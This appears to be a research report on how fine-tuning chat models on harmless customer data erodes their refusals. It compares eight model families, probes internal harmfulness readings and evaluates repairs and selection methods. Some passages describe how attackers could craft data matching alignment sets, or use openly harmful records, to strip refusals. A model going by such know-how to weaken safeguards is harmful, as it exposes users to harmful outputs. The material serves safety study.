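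Keeping a choice of models ready takes far more computing than comparing them. Aligning one of the rebuilt Llama-2 models took about ten hours on eight GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, which is roughly 500 to 1,000 times as much as a comparison. The models were small, and Meta had already pretrained them. A provider that hosts models from several developers, as Microsoft does, already has a choice of models, but it has to test and run each one. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) puts evaluation at 10 to 20% of the computing budget while its developers were working out how to train their 7-billion-weight model. Serving also becomes less efficient, because LoRA saves the most when many customers' small additions can share one copy of the base model, and spreading those customers over five base models means keeping five copies running.

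Choosing the base model this way may also give the customer a model that is worse at the job. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reports results for four chat models of similar size trained on the same five tasks. OLMo 2 was the safest, giving harmful answers to 0.95% of test requests on average, compared with 16.41% for Qwen2.5. But Qwen2.5 solved 47% of a set of hard mathematics problems after training on that subject, compared with 18% for OLMo 2, and it answered 62% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 49%. A customer building a mathematics tutor would have reason to prefer Qwen2.5. The diagram of the selection procedure lists "better task performance" as a benefit of the chosen model, but the score does not measure how well a model does the task, so model C in the invented example might have the most durable refusals and still write the worst summaries.

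The choice can also go out of date if the customer fine-tunes again on different data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats repeated fine-tuning as the realistic case, and trains each model in turn on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. A base model that suited the first dataset may not suit the fourth. If the shop came back a year later with data for drafting replies to complaints, the provider could stay with model C or start again from another base model. Starting again would require retraining on both the old and new data, and the shop would have to retest its application.

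### The step nobody has tested

Within each comparison, the experiment held the pretrained model fixed and changed only the refusals. The models that a real fine-tuning service offers also differ in size, pretraining, alignment method and number of refusals, and any of these differences could matter more than similarity. The paper does not test whether the similarity score can rank such models.

The paper's tables allow a rough check because they include results for models aligned with different numbers of refusals. Suppose a provider had to choose among models built from one pretrained model and aligned with the most similar refusals, the least similar, a random selection or the full set. The procedure would pick the model aligned with the 1,000 least similar refusals, since those were selected to have the lowest average similarity. The table compares that model's harmful compliance after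 customer training with that of the model aligned with all 7,774 refusals.

| Pretrained model | Customer data | The procedure's choice | All 7,774 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 45.33% | 32.33% |
| Llama-2-7B | SAMSum | 47.67% | 29.67% |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 50.33% | 38.00% |
| Llama-2-13B | SAMSum | 77.00% | 53.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Alpaca | 68.33% | 65.67% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAMSum | 68.33% | 71.67% |
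| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 77.67% | 63.00% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAMSum | 58.67% | 52.33% |

The procedure selects the worse of the two models in seven of the eight cases, with an average loss of about 11 percentage points. On Llama-2-7B, the model it selects even did worse than the model aligned with the 5,000 *most* similar refusals.

A careful provider would probably avoid this mistake, because an ordinary safety test would have shown the difference between the models. Before any customer training, the Llama-2-7B model with the 1,000 least similar refusals already answered about 21% of the harmful requests, while the one with the full set answered 3.33%. The score might still help to choose between models that do equally well on such a test, but it can't replace the test.

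Differences between pretrained models are a harder problem. In one version of the experiment, all five pretrained models received the same 7,774 refusals. After they were trained on SAMSum, their harmful compliance ranged from 29.67% for Llama-2-7B to 71.67% for Gemma-2-2B. Comparing the texts alone would give all five the same similarity score, because the refusals and the customer data were the same for every model. The 42-point spread must come from something else, and it is several times the usual effect of similarity.

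High similarity also clearly helps in one case. Fang and colleagues mixed some of OLMo 2's own alignment data into its customer training data, as one record in ten, which should raise the similarity score. Harmful answers fell on all five tasks, from an average of 0.95% to 0.60%. Hsiung and colleagues could fairly reply that their explanation concerns customer data that reward helpful answers, and that refusals are a different matter, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A crisis line whose records include many careful refusals might get a high score and have its fine-tuning job refused as a result. A provider that adds safety examples before computing the score would make a safer job look riskier.

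As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have tested choosing between models by similarity. Later work mostly scores the customer's records for a base model that has already been chosen. *Follow the Gradient* describes two such methods besides its own. SEAL learns which records to favour by checking how training on them affects the model's error on a set of safe examples. DataShield finds the direction in the model's representations that separates compliant answers from refusals, and ranks records by how far they shift along it. A provider can use these methods to decide which records to drop, but they were not built for choosing which of three models to train.

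### Scores on different scales

Even if similarity predicts durability, scores from different models may not be comparable. Hsiung and colleagues plot the similarity scores between their refusals and the four customer datasets for three models. The axis runs from 0 to 0.8 for Llama-2-7B, from 0.2 to 1.0 for Gemma-2-9B and from −0.4 to 1.0 for Qwen3-0.6B. The scores depend partly on how each model arranges its representations, and some models give almost any two texts a fairly high cosine similarity.

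This could reverse the ranking in the invented example. Suppose two unrelated texts typically score 0.55 in model A and 0.05 in model C. Model A's 0.62 is then only 0.07 above its background score, while model C's 0.31 is 0.26 above, so the provider has trained the wrong model. Subtracting each model's background score would help, though the provider would have to decide which texts count as unrelated.

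A cleaner fix is to use a shared encoder, a separate model that turns all the texts into representations. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used one to match texts that OLMo 2 produced with examples from its training data. It gave a similarity score of 0.986 to two versions of an arithmetic question that differed mainly in their answer options, whereas a letter-by-letter comparison gave 0.699. So a shared encoder can recognise texts with the same content, and it puts every candidate's alignment data on one scale. However, it departs from the explanation behind the proposal, which is about overlap inside the model that the customer trains. An encoder designed to match meaning may also register format only weakly, which matters because numbered lists were among the harmless records that He and colleagues found most damaging to safety.

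Safety training also complicates using each candidate's own representations. The finished models a provider offers have had this training, unlike the model that Hsiung and colleagues used for their ranking, and it may have changed how they represent refusals.

Similarity scores also depend on the choice of model layer and reference examples. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), a method for removing risky customer records, first finds the layer most sensitive to safety, then compares each record with both unsafe and safe examples. The 1,000 Alpaca records ranked safest using only the unsafe examples damaged a Llama 3 model's safety significantly more than the 1,000 ranked safest using both sets. Hsiung and colleagues' score also uses only one reference set, the refusals.

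### Secret alignment data

Most providers could not compute the score for models they did not build, because developers rarely release their alignment data, even when they release the weights. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares several officially released chat models and reports that the large differences in how they refuse are hard to explain, because the developers have not disclosed the data or the training. Of Fang and colleagues' four models, only OLMo 2 came with its training data. OpenAI could run the comparison on its own models, but Microsoft would need Meta's help to run it on Meta's.

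Hsiung and colleagues call for more secrecy around alignment data, arguing that an attacker who had it could write customer data to match and so weaken the refusals more effectively. Their evidence is indirect, because they matched the refusals to the customer data and did not test the reverse. An attacker could also more simply use openly harmful data. After training on a hundred such records, every version of Llama-2-7B in the study answered at least 64% of the harmful requests, whichever refusals it had learned from. Secrecy matters more for a provider with good screening, since harmless-looking imitations might get past a filter that stops openly harmful records. It also offers less protection than it seems to for models with public weights. Barbero and colleagues recovered a significant amount of alignment data from such models, though their method does not carry over directly to closed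 ones.

The advice to keep alignment data secret conflicts with the proposal, because customers and regulators could not check a provider's claim to have chosen the safer model, and other companies that host the model could not make the choice themselves. Ai2, a non-profit institute that develops the Olmo models and publishes their training data, said in November 2026 that outside researchers had used its releases to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge that would have stayed hidden in a closed system. Ai2 has a stake in arguing for openness, but nobody could have made the criticisms of the selection procedure given here if Hsiung and colleagues had used a secret set of refusals.

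A developer may be able to let hosts score their customers' data without sharing its alignment data. The score depends on the alignment data only through their average, ā, so the developer could publish just that list of numbers, computed with an agreed encoder. The list would still reveal some of what the developer wants to hide, and hosts would have to trust that the developer had computed it honestly.

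A host could also estimate the missing data. Fang and colleagues prompt a chat model to write safety-related requests and then answer them, and use the results as a substitute for its alignment data. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, the substitutes for OLMo 2 scored 0.455 against the real requests and 0.646 against the real answers, clearly above the averages of 0.293 and 0.244 for three public safety datasets. OLMo 2 was the only one of the four models for which the researchers could make this comparison. They used the substitutes to preserve refusals during training, and it is unknown whether the substitutes are close enough to the originals to rank candidate models.

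### Olmo as a test case

The Olmo models would allow a proper test of whether the similarity effect appears in a model with a more realistic alignment process. The technical report for *Olmo 3* lists the sources of its alignment data. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples in the first stage of training for the 7-billion-weight reasoning model came from three safety collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the published Olmo 3 recipe through its first two stages, with 2.1 million examples and then 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Repeating this training with different refusals is therefore feasible.

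Testing the choice between different models is harder because it requires several models whose public alignment data differ. Olmo 3 reuses the safety prompts of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project, so a score based on the prompts would hardly differ between the two. Ai2's latest release, Olmicro, is a suite of five small models with a shared design and training recipe. Researchers could train versions of each model on different sets of refusals to test whether similarity or model size matters more, although the largest has only 2.7 billion weights.

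The proposal can be checked without new training, using results from Cao and colleagues. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-13B, whose alignment data are public, and found that school mathematics problems weakened its refusals while medical exam questions did not. If similarity is a good guide, the model's alignment data should be more similar to the mathematics problems than to the medical questions. Both scores would come from the same model, so they would be on the same scale. A single pair of datasets would prove little, but if the alignment data were clearly more similar to the medical questions, that would count against the proposal.

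### The best case for using it

The strongest argument for the method is that it can be applied before any training and takes minutes. It can help when a customer's records are all harmless and a content filter has nothing to find. It also gives that customer another model to try, which is better than telling them to review the data and resubmit.

Choosing the base model this way may also add to other protections. On Llama-2-7B, Hsiung and colleagues combined their alignment sets with two defences that mix safety examples into the customer's training. One of them also attaches a secret phrase to those examples, which the provider later adds to users' requests to trigger the safe behaviour. The model trained on the refusals least similar to the customer data did better than the one trained on the most similar refusals in all 16 comparisons, though adding the safety examples usually made a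 bigger difference than the choice of refusals. These runs are not independent either, but they give no sign that the defences cancel the benefit.

The similarity score is probably best used as a tie-breaker. A provider that already has the alignment data, and has two models that do equally well on safety tests and on the customer's task, loses almost nothing by training the one with the lower score. With only two or three candidates, though, it could also train each briefly on a sample of the customer's data and count the harmful answers. Hsiung and colleagues' training runs on a hundred records took about three minutes each. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance typically rose 22 points over 200 updates, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 updates. A short trial would miss some slower damage, and its result would depend partly on chance,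 but it measures the loss of refusals directly and needs no alignment data.

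## The same customer data tried on eight chat models

Steering a customer towards a particular base model is worthwhile only if the choice makes a real difference. Cao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this, because they trained eight finished chat models on the same harmless datasets with the same recipe. Their appendix lists the result for each of the 138 fine-tuned models they built.

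### The runs and the ten-point threshold

The eight models come from five families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen3, Mistral's Ministral, Google's Gemma and Ai2's OLMo. Seven are dense models with 8 to 32 billion weights, which use all their weights for every token. The eighth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.

Three of the datasets are instruction-style: Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests). The other two, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions), contain problems with definite answers. Each LoRA run used 1,600 records over 200 updates. The researchers trained each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, producing 120 LoRA models. They also trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the three instruction-style datasets, producing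 18 more models.

A run counted as having "weakened refusal" if harmful compliance rose at least 10 percentage points above the base model's, or at least 29 more harmful answers on a test of 288 harmful requests. Of the 138 runs, 84 met this threshold: 66 of the 120 LoRA runs and all 18 others.

| Base model | Before | Runs over the threshold | After, in those runs | After, in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
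| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |
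| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4% | none |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 40.6–70.8% | none |

The threshold is arbitrary, and the count depends on it. With a 5-point threshold, 74 of the 120 LoRA runs would have crossed it, and with a 15-point threshold only 53. Qwen3-32B would drop from nine runs to three. The threshold also measures the rise, not the final level, which favours models that start badly. A Qwen3-30B-A3B run that ended at 11.1% counts as weakened, while a Gemma run that ended at 15.3% does not.

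Training changed how the models ranked on safety. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were the safest beforehand, each with two harmful answers out of 288. After training on the instruction-style datasets, Llama averaged 44% harmful answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B 18%. Gemma started second from last, with 21 harmful answers, and finished with the lowest average, 16%, though Qwen3-32B's 17% is too close to rank the two confidently. Ministral was the worst both before and after training. Six of the eight models started with between two and nine harmful answers, so their initial order means little.

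### Separating the effects of data, model and chance

The next table gives average harmful compliance over the three seeds for each LoRA combination.

| Base model | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 45.2% | 38.9% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.6% | 28.3% | 28.4% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 65.7% | 49.5% | 82.5% | 23.7% | 24.4% |
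| Gemma-3-12B | 20.6% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 23.0% | 38.2% | 9.0% | 28.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.6% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 19.0% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

In a standard breakdown, the dataset accounts for about 47% of the variance in the 120 rises, the base model for 20%, particular combinations of model and dataset for 27%, and the seed for 6%. Nearly all of the dataset's share comes from the gap between the instruction-style sets and the other two. Within the 72 instruction-style runs, the base model accounts for about 66% of the variance, combinations for 22%, seeds for 12%, and the dataset for less than 1%.

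Most of these base models would do for a customer training on school mathematics or exam questions, but the choice matters a great deal for one training on general instructions. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly three times as many harmful answers as Qwen3-32B. These results cover only eight models, and Llama and Ministral account for about two thirds of the differences between models on the instruction-style data.

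The 27% for combinations comes partly from OLMo-2-13B. Fine-tuning on GSM8K changed harmful compliance by at most 3 points in the other seven models, but raised it by 24, 23 and 35 points in OLMo's three runs. Code-Alpaca, which took Ministral to 82.5%, raised OLMo's harmful compliance by only 8 points on average. OLMo would therefore be a poor choice for a mathematics tutor and a good one for a coding assistant, which nobody could have predicted from its starting score of 1.0%.

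Other studies have also found that a dataset's effect on safety depends on the base model. Springer and colleagues trained two small models on a hundred random GSM8K problems and had a judge score the harm in their answers from 1 to 5. With LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's stayed at 1.1. GSM8K had no effect on the larger Qwen3 models in Cao and colleagues' runs, so sensitivity to mathematics data doesn't seem to be consistent within a model family. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training on the SAMSum chat summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% but left Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's at about 2%.

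Nobody has explained OLMo's result. One possibility is that the mathematics problems resemble OLMo's alignment data. Another is that training does more harm when the answers are unfamiliar to the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B. Training that model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the originals. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the same dataset could be risky for one model and safe for another. Cao and colleagues did not measure how familiar the answers were to each model, but a provider easily could, by checking how much probability each candidate model gives to the customer's answers before training.

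### How far one run can mislead

The median gap of 5 points between the best and worst seed includes many GSM8K and MedQA runs in which safety did not change. On the instruction-style datasets alone, the median gap is about 7 points. The 26-point gap came from Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca, where the three runs ended at 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. When the researchers trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the results ranged even more widely, from 53.5% to 84.4%. In four of the 40 LoRA combinations, the results fell on both sides of the 10-point threshold, so the same job on the same model would count as harmful or harmless depending on the seed.

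Fraser and colleagues found the same problem with a different test and different models. They trained each model five times on each dataset. After four passes over Dolly, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the run.

A provider comparing candidate models by trial runs needs to allow for variation between seeds. On the instruction-style data, the standard deviation between Cao and colleagues' seeds is about 6 points on average, so two models tried once each would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With three runs each, they would have to differ by about 10. Some differences in the table are large enough. All nine of Llama-3.1-8B's instruction-style runs ended higher than all nine of Qwen3-8B's, though the closest two were 34.0% and 33.7%. The differences between Gemma-3-12B and the two largest Qwen3 models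 could easily be due to chance.

### LoRA against training all the weights

On the instruction-style datasets, training all the weights instead of using LoRA raised Llama-3.1-8B's average harmful compliance from 44% to 76%, and Qwen3-8B's from 27% to 52%. The choice of method may not explain the whole difference, because the LoRA runs also changed only the attention layers and used ten times the learning rate. Gentler settings might have reduced the damage in the runs that trained all the weights.

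*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports a larger gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA when the training set is small. After training on 100 Alpaca records, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 75.4% of requests with full fine-tuning and 2.4% with LoRA. At 5,000 records, the figures were 71.2% and 44.8%. LoRA's protection therefore weakened with more data on Llama, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with LoRA on 5,000 records still gave harmful answers to only 9.1% of requests.

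Those runs on all the weights also severely damaged general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on a hundred records and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is close to guessing among four options. With LoRA it never fell below 65%. A customer would reject a model that had lost most of its knowledge, so the worst safety figures from training all the weights probably overstate how unsafe a model released by a working service would be.

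LoRA gives no such protection against openly harmful data. In Springer and colleagues' tests with a hundred harmful records, the LoRA versions of both models scored higher for harm than the versions with all weights trained. LoRA's protection therefore mainly helps honest customers, and many services already provide it because they use LoRA to save money.

### Why the families differ

The comparison can't establish that alignment data caused the differences between families, because the models also differ in pretraining data, architecture, size and alignment method. Meta used supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. Google used reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. Ai2 combined supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, and Mistral has not described its method. Size alone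 can't explain the differences, because the three 8-billion-weight models averaged 27%, 44% and 66% on the instruction-style data.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 10,000 additional refusals, then on 5,000 Alpaca records with LoRA. The extra refusals lowered Llama's harmful compliance from 44.8% to 31.2% but raised Qwen's from 9.1% to 16.7%. The experiment used only two seeds, so Qwen's rise could be noise, but the refusals clearly did not help Qwen as they helped Llama. The reason may be that each model still carried its developer's original alignment.

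*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against deliberate tampering and found that none held up in the worst case. It also found that post-training may have opposite effects on durability in the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families.

The Gemma results are weak evidence that alignment matters. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SAMSum barely changed the safety of Google's own Gemma chat model. Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models from pretrained Gemma and 7,774 refusals, and after fine-tuning on the same dataset, those models answered 52% and 72% of harmful requests. Whatever protects Google's version was probably added after pretraining. But the two studies used different generations of Gemma, training recipes and tests, and Google's post-training involves far more than refusals.

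The Qwen3 models can be compared by size, with caution, because they share a developer and a generation. Average harmful compliance on the instruction-style datasets was 27% for the 8-billion-weight model, 19% for the 14-billion and 17% for the 32-billion. The difference between the two smaller models is more informative than the difference between the two larger ones, because Alibaba distilled both smaller models from larger Qwen3 models. It trained the 32-billion model directly, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the two larger models differ in training method as well as size. The 2-point difference between them is also too small to distinguish from chance.

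Cao and colleagues' training settings may explain part of the first step. LoRA additions of a fixed rank make up a smaller share of a larger model's weights, so the same settings may have changed the larger models less. Larger models also aren't always safer when compared across families. OLMo-2-13B averaged 23% on these datasets, more than the slightly smaller Gemma-3-12B.

Cao and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before it answers, on the instruction-style datasets, but it almost stopped reasoning because the records contained only direct answers. They left it out of the comparison because a judge would have been given a different kind of text before and after training. The results therefore provide little evidence about how such training would affect a reasoning model's refusals.

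### Looking for the lost refusals inside the model

A tuned model might answer a harmful request because its internal state no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction survives but doesn't lead to a refusal. The refusal rate doesn't show which is happening, so Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from a model's representations.

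They took readings at two places in the input. The first is at the last token of the user's request, where the model has just processed everything the user wrote. The chat system then adds a few fixed tokens to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The second reading is at the last of these, where the model computes the first word of its answer.

For each layer of each base model, they trained a probe at both places on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. They then froze the probes and applied them, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models, using 576 new requests. Training new probes on each tuned model would have shown only that the information was still there in some form. The frozen ones test whether it is still where the base model had it. The separation between the two kinds of request is

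d′ = (mean score for harmful − mean score for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

and "retention" is the tuned model's d′ divided by the base model's. A retention of 1 means that the old probe works as well as before.

Measured at the end of the request, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 tuned models, even the Ministral model that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, median retention was 0.87 in the runs that kept their refusals and 0.38 in those that lost them. Lower retention at that point went with a larger rise in harmful compliance (rank correlation −0.87).

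On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, Llama-3.1-8B's reading for the request about robbing a bank was 1.02 just before the answer. It was 1.01 after training on GSM8K, when the model still refused, and 0.52 after training on Alpaca, when the model offered a plan. Across the models that lost refusals, the median reading just before the answer was 0.39 for requests they answered and 0.62 for those they still refused. At the end of the request, the reading for the answered requests was still 0.95.

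Some change just before the answer is normal, because fine-tuning trains the model to start its answers differently. As a control, the researchers trained a probe to detect whether a request was long or short. This probe's retention also fell at this point, to 0.72 where refusals persisted and 0.58 where they didn't. But the harmfulness reading tracked the loss of refusals much more closely.

The intact reading at the end of the request may partly reflect style, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe can pick up differences in style. On requests from other collections, the probes were less accurate even on the base models, and median retention at the end of the request fell to 0.84 in the runs that lost refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, likewise found that a frozen probe still ranked harmful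 requests above harmless ones after harmful fine-tuning. But pretrained models with no safety training separated them almost as well, so the surviving signal may have little to do with alignment. Cao and colleagues also do not claim that the weaker reading before the answer causes the loss of refusals, and both could be effects of something else.

### What each account implies for repair

Qi, Panda and colleagues had already argued that alignment is "shallow", meaning that it mostly changes the first few words of an answer. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had not learned to refuse, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. If a refusal depends this much on its opening words, customer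 training can remove it by changing only those words. Cao and colleagues' result fits this well, since the reading weakens exactly where the model computes the first word.

The repair that follows is to protect the opening of the answer during training. Qi, Panda and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution to the weight update by

w = 2σ(β(log p_base − log p_tuned))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and the two p's are the probabilities that the base model and the tuned model give to the customer's token. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the tuned model comes to favour the token more than the base model did. A larger β makes it shrink sooner, and the researchers set β high for the first five tokens and low for the rest. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this reduced harmful compliance after SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.2%, at a small cost in the quality of the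 summaries. On GSM8K there was little to repair (3.3% fell to 2.0%), and accuracy dropped from 41.7% to 37.4%. A provider that applied the constraint to every job would be charging some customers for protection they hardly needed.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* places the damage in the last layers of the network. The paper measures how sharply the model's refusals respond to small changes in the weights. After training on a hundred Alpaca records, this sensitivity rose 11-fold in part of the final layer, while the equivalent figure for science questions barely changed. The paper's other main evidence is that copying the final layer's activity from the original model restores almost all of the model's preference for refusing. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the final layer's state almost determines the next word, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage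 began. Cao and colleagues found that the models that lost refusals began to diverge from those that kept them 30% to 69% of the way through the network, well before the last layers.

Both studies nevertheless suggest that the model keeps most of what it needs to refuse. If so, a little further training should repair it. In the *When Safety Routing Breaks* tests, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after training on a hundred benign records, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000.

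Springer and colleagues' theory is less encouraging. If the curvature of the customer's training objective keeps bending the weights towards the directions that matter for refusals, a provider can't just identify and block those directions at the start. It would have to track them throughout the run, which takes a lot of computation. The researchers propose a warning score that takes less computation and measures how far the finished update lies along the sensitive directions. The score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones when the researchers trained all the weights, but it didn't separate them clearly with LoRA, which a fine-tuning service is most likely to use.

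Cao and colleagues' checkpoints don't show whether the theory is right. If damage grew with the fourth power of the number of updates, it would have increased 16-fold between 25 and 50 updates. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise in harmful compliance only doubled, from 9 points to 18, and then levelled off. But the theory describes the earliest part of training, and any fourth-power growth could have ended before the first checkpoint. The theory also defines damage by the probabilities of safe answers rather than a count of harmful ones.

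Cao and colleagues suggest two uses for their readings. A provider could run the probe at the end of the request as a monitor, since fine-tuning leaves it intact. But the probe flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new collections, even in the base models, so it would need much more varied training data. The reading just before the answer could rank several tuned versions of one model by how much refusal they had lost, without generating any answers. It can't compare different base models, however, because some Gemma runs that stayed under the 10-point threshold had lower retention than every Qwen3-32B run that crossed it.

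## Whether safety scores taken before fine-tuning predict those taken after

In Cao and colleagues' comparison of eight models, the order of the models by safety before customer training had almost no relation to their order afterwards. The rank correlation between harmful compliance before training and average harmful compliance after training on the instruction-style datasets was 0.02, where 1 would mean an unchanged order and 0 no relation. Ministral was the worst model both before and after, but the starting scores did not help predict the order of the other seven. A provider that has no time for trials and offers the model with the best published safety score is relying on the order staying roughly the same through customer training.

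### A hundred models, tested again

Eight models is a small sample. Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, analysed 100. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, which the researchers tested alongside the originals. The deployed models show what happens in practice, but each maker chose its own data and may have added safety training, so a change is easier to attribute to the fine-tuning in the controlled adaptations.

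Fine-tuning on harmless data changed the models' measured safety a lot, and by very different amounts. Models frequently improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others. For a provider choosing a model by its published score, this variation is a bigger problem than the size of the changes, because if every model's score fell by 20 points, the safest model would still be the safest. And if a model improves on one benchmark but gets worse on another, which model looks safest depends on the benchmark the provider read.

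*SafeTune* (2026), which introduces a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, reports more uniform results. After one pass of LoRA training on harmless data, 15 of 16 tuned models refused less than the models they came from, by up to 64.5 percentage points. The two results are compatible because SafeTune's score averages seven refusal benchmarks, and an average hides benchmarks that move in opposite directions. Khan and colleagues also used domain-specific tests, which may cover quite different behaviour.

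Safety in this wider sense can get worse even when a model's refusals don't change. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to select training data, reports that fine-tuning on programming requests increased a model's stereotype bias. In a medical setting, training improved scores on the MedQA exam questions, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell under every standard data-selection method. In one of the study's four settings, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were trying to protect. Training on MedQA had barely changed refusals in any of Cao and colleagues' eight models, so a medical chatbot could plausibly pass a refusal test and still have become less truthful.

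### A three-point lead

Suppose model A answers 3% of 300 harmful requests before any customer training and model B answers 6%. The difference is nine answers, or 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 6 points, so A's lead may come from the choice of test requests.

Even a real lead would not count for much. Each model's final score is its starting score plus whatever the training adds, and in the eight-model comparison the average rise on instruction-style data had a standard deviation of about 12 points between models. If the rises are roughly normal and unrelated to the starting scores, the difference between two models' rises has a standard deviation of 12√2, or 17 points. The probability that A is still safer after training is then

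P = Φ(3/17) ≈ 0.57

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is slightly better than tossing a coin. A ten-point lead would raise the probability to about 72%.

Llama and Ministral account for much of that 12-point spread. Without them, the spread falls to 5.4 points and A's chance of staying ahead rises to 65%. These are rough figures from a handful of models, but with or without those two, a provider that picks A for its three-point lead will often get the model that is less safe after fine-tuning.

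A published safety score is still useful for ruling out models. A model that answers a quarter of harmful requests before fine-tuning is unlikely to be a good choice afterwards.

### How the set-up changes the score

The score after training is also unstable. Fraser and colleagues tested how much it depends on details that a researcher might not think to report. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 records from Alpaca and the same number from Dolly, with five random seeds for each combination, and saved the model after each of five epochs. This produced 100 tuned models, and runs that trained Llama on its own answers produced another 50. They scored the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories, by the share of instructions each model fulfilled.

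The same model scored differently across five repeats of the test at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words), and the range of scores was generally wider for tuned models than for the originals. One tuned model received the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students twice. It rebuked the user the first time, but the second time it called the students enemies and a danger to the nation. A provider that ran the test only once could have recorded either a refusal or a failure.

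Changing the seed as well produced the largest gap, nine points on Dolly, or about 40 of 440 requests. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harm score of every tuned Llama configuration but had no discernible effect on Mistral. A comparison at temperature 0 would therefore make tuned Llama look safer than it is when users run it at 0.7. Extra epochs either raised the score further or left it as high as earlier training had made it.

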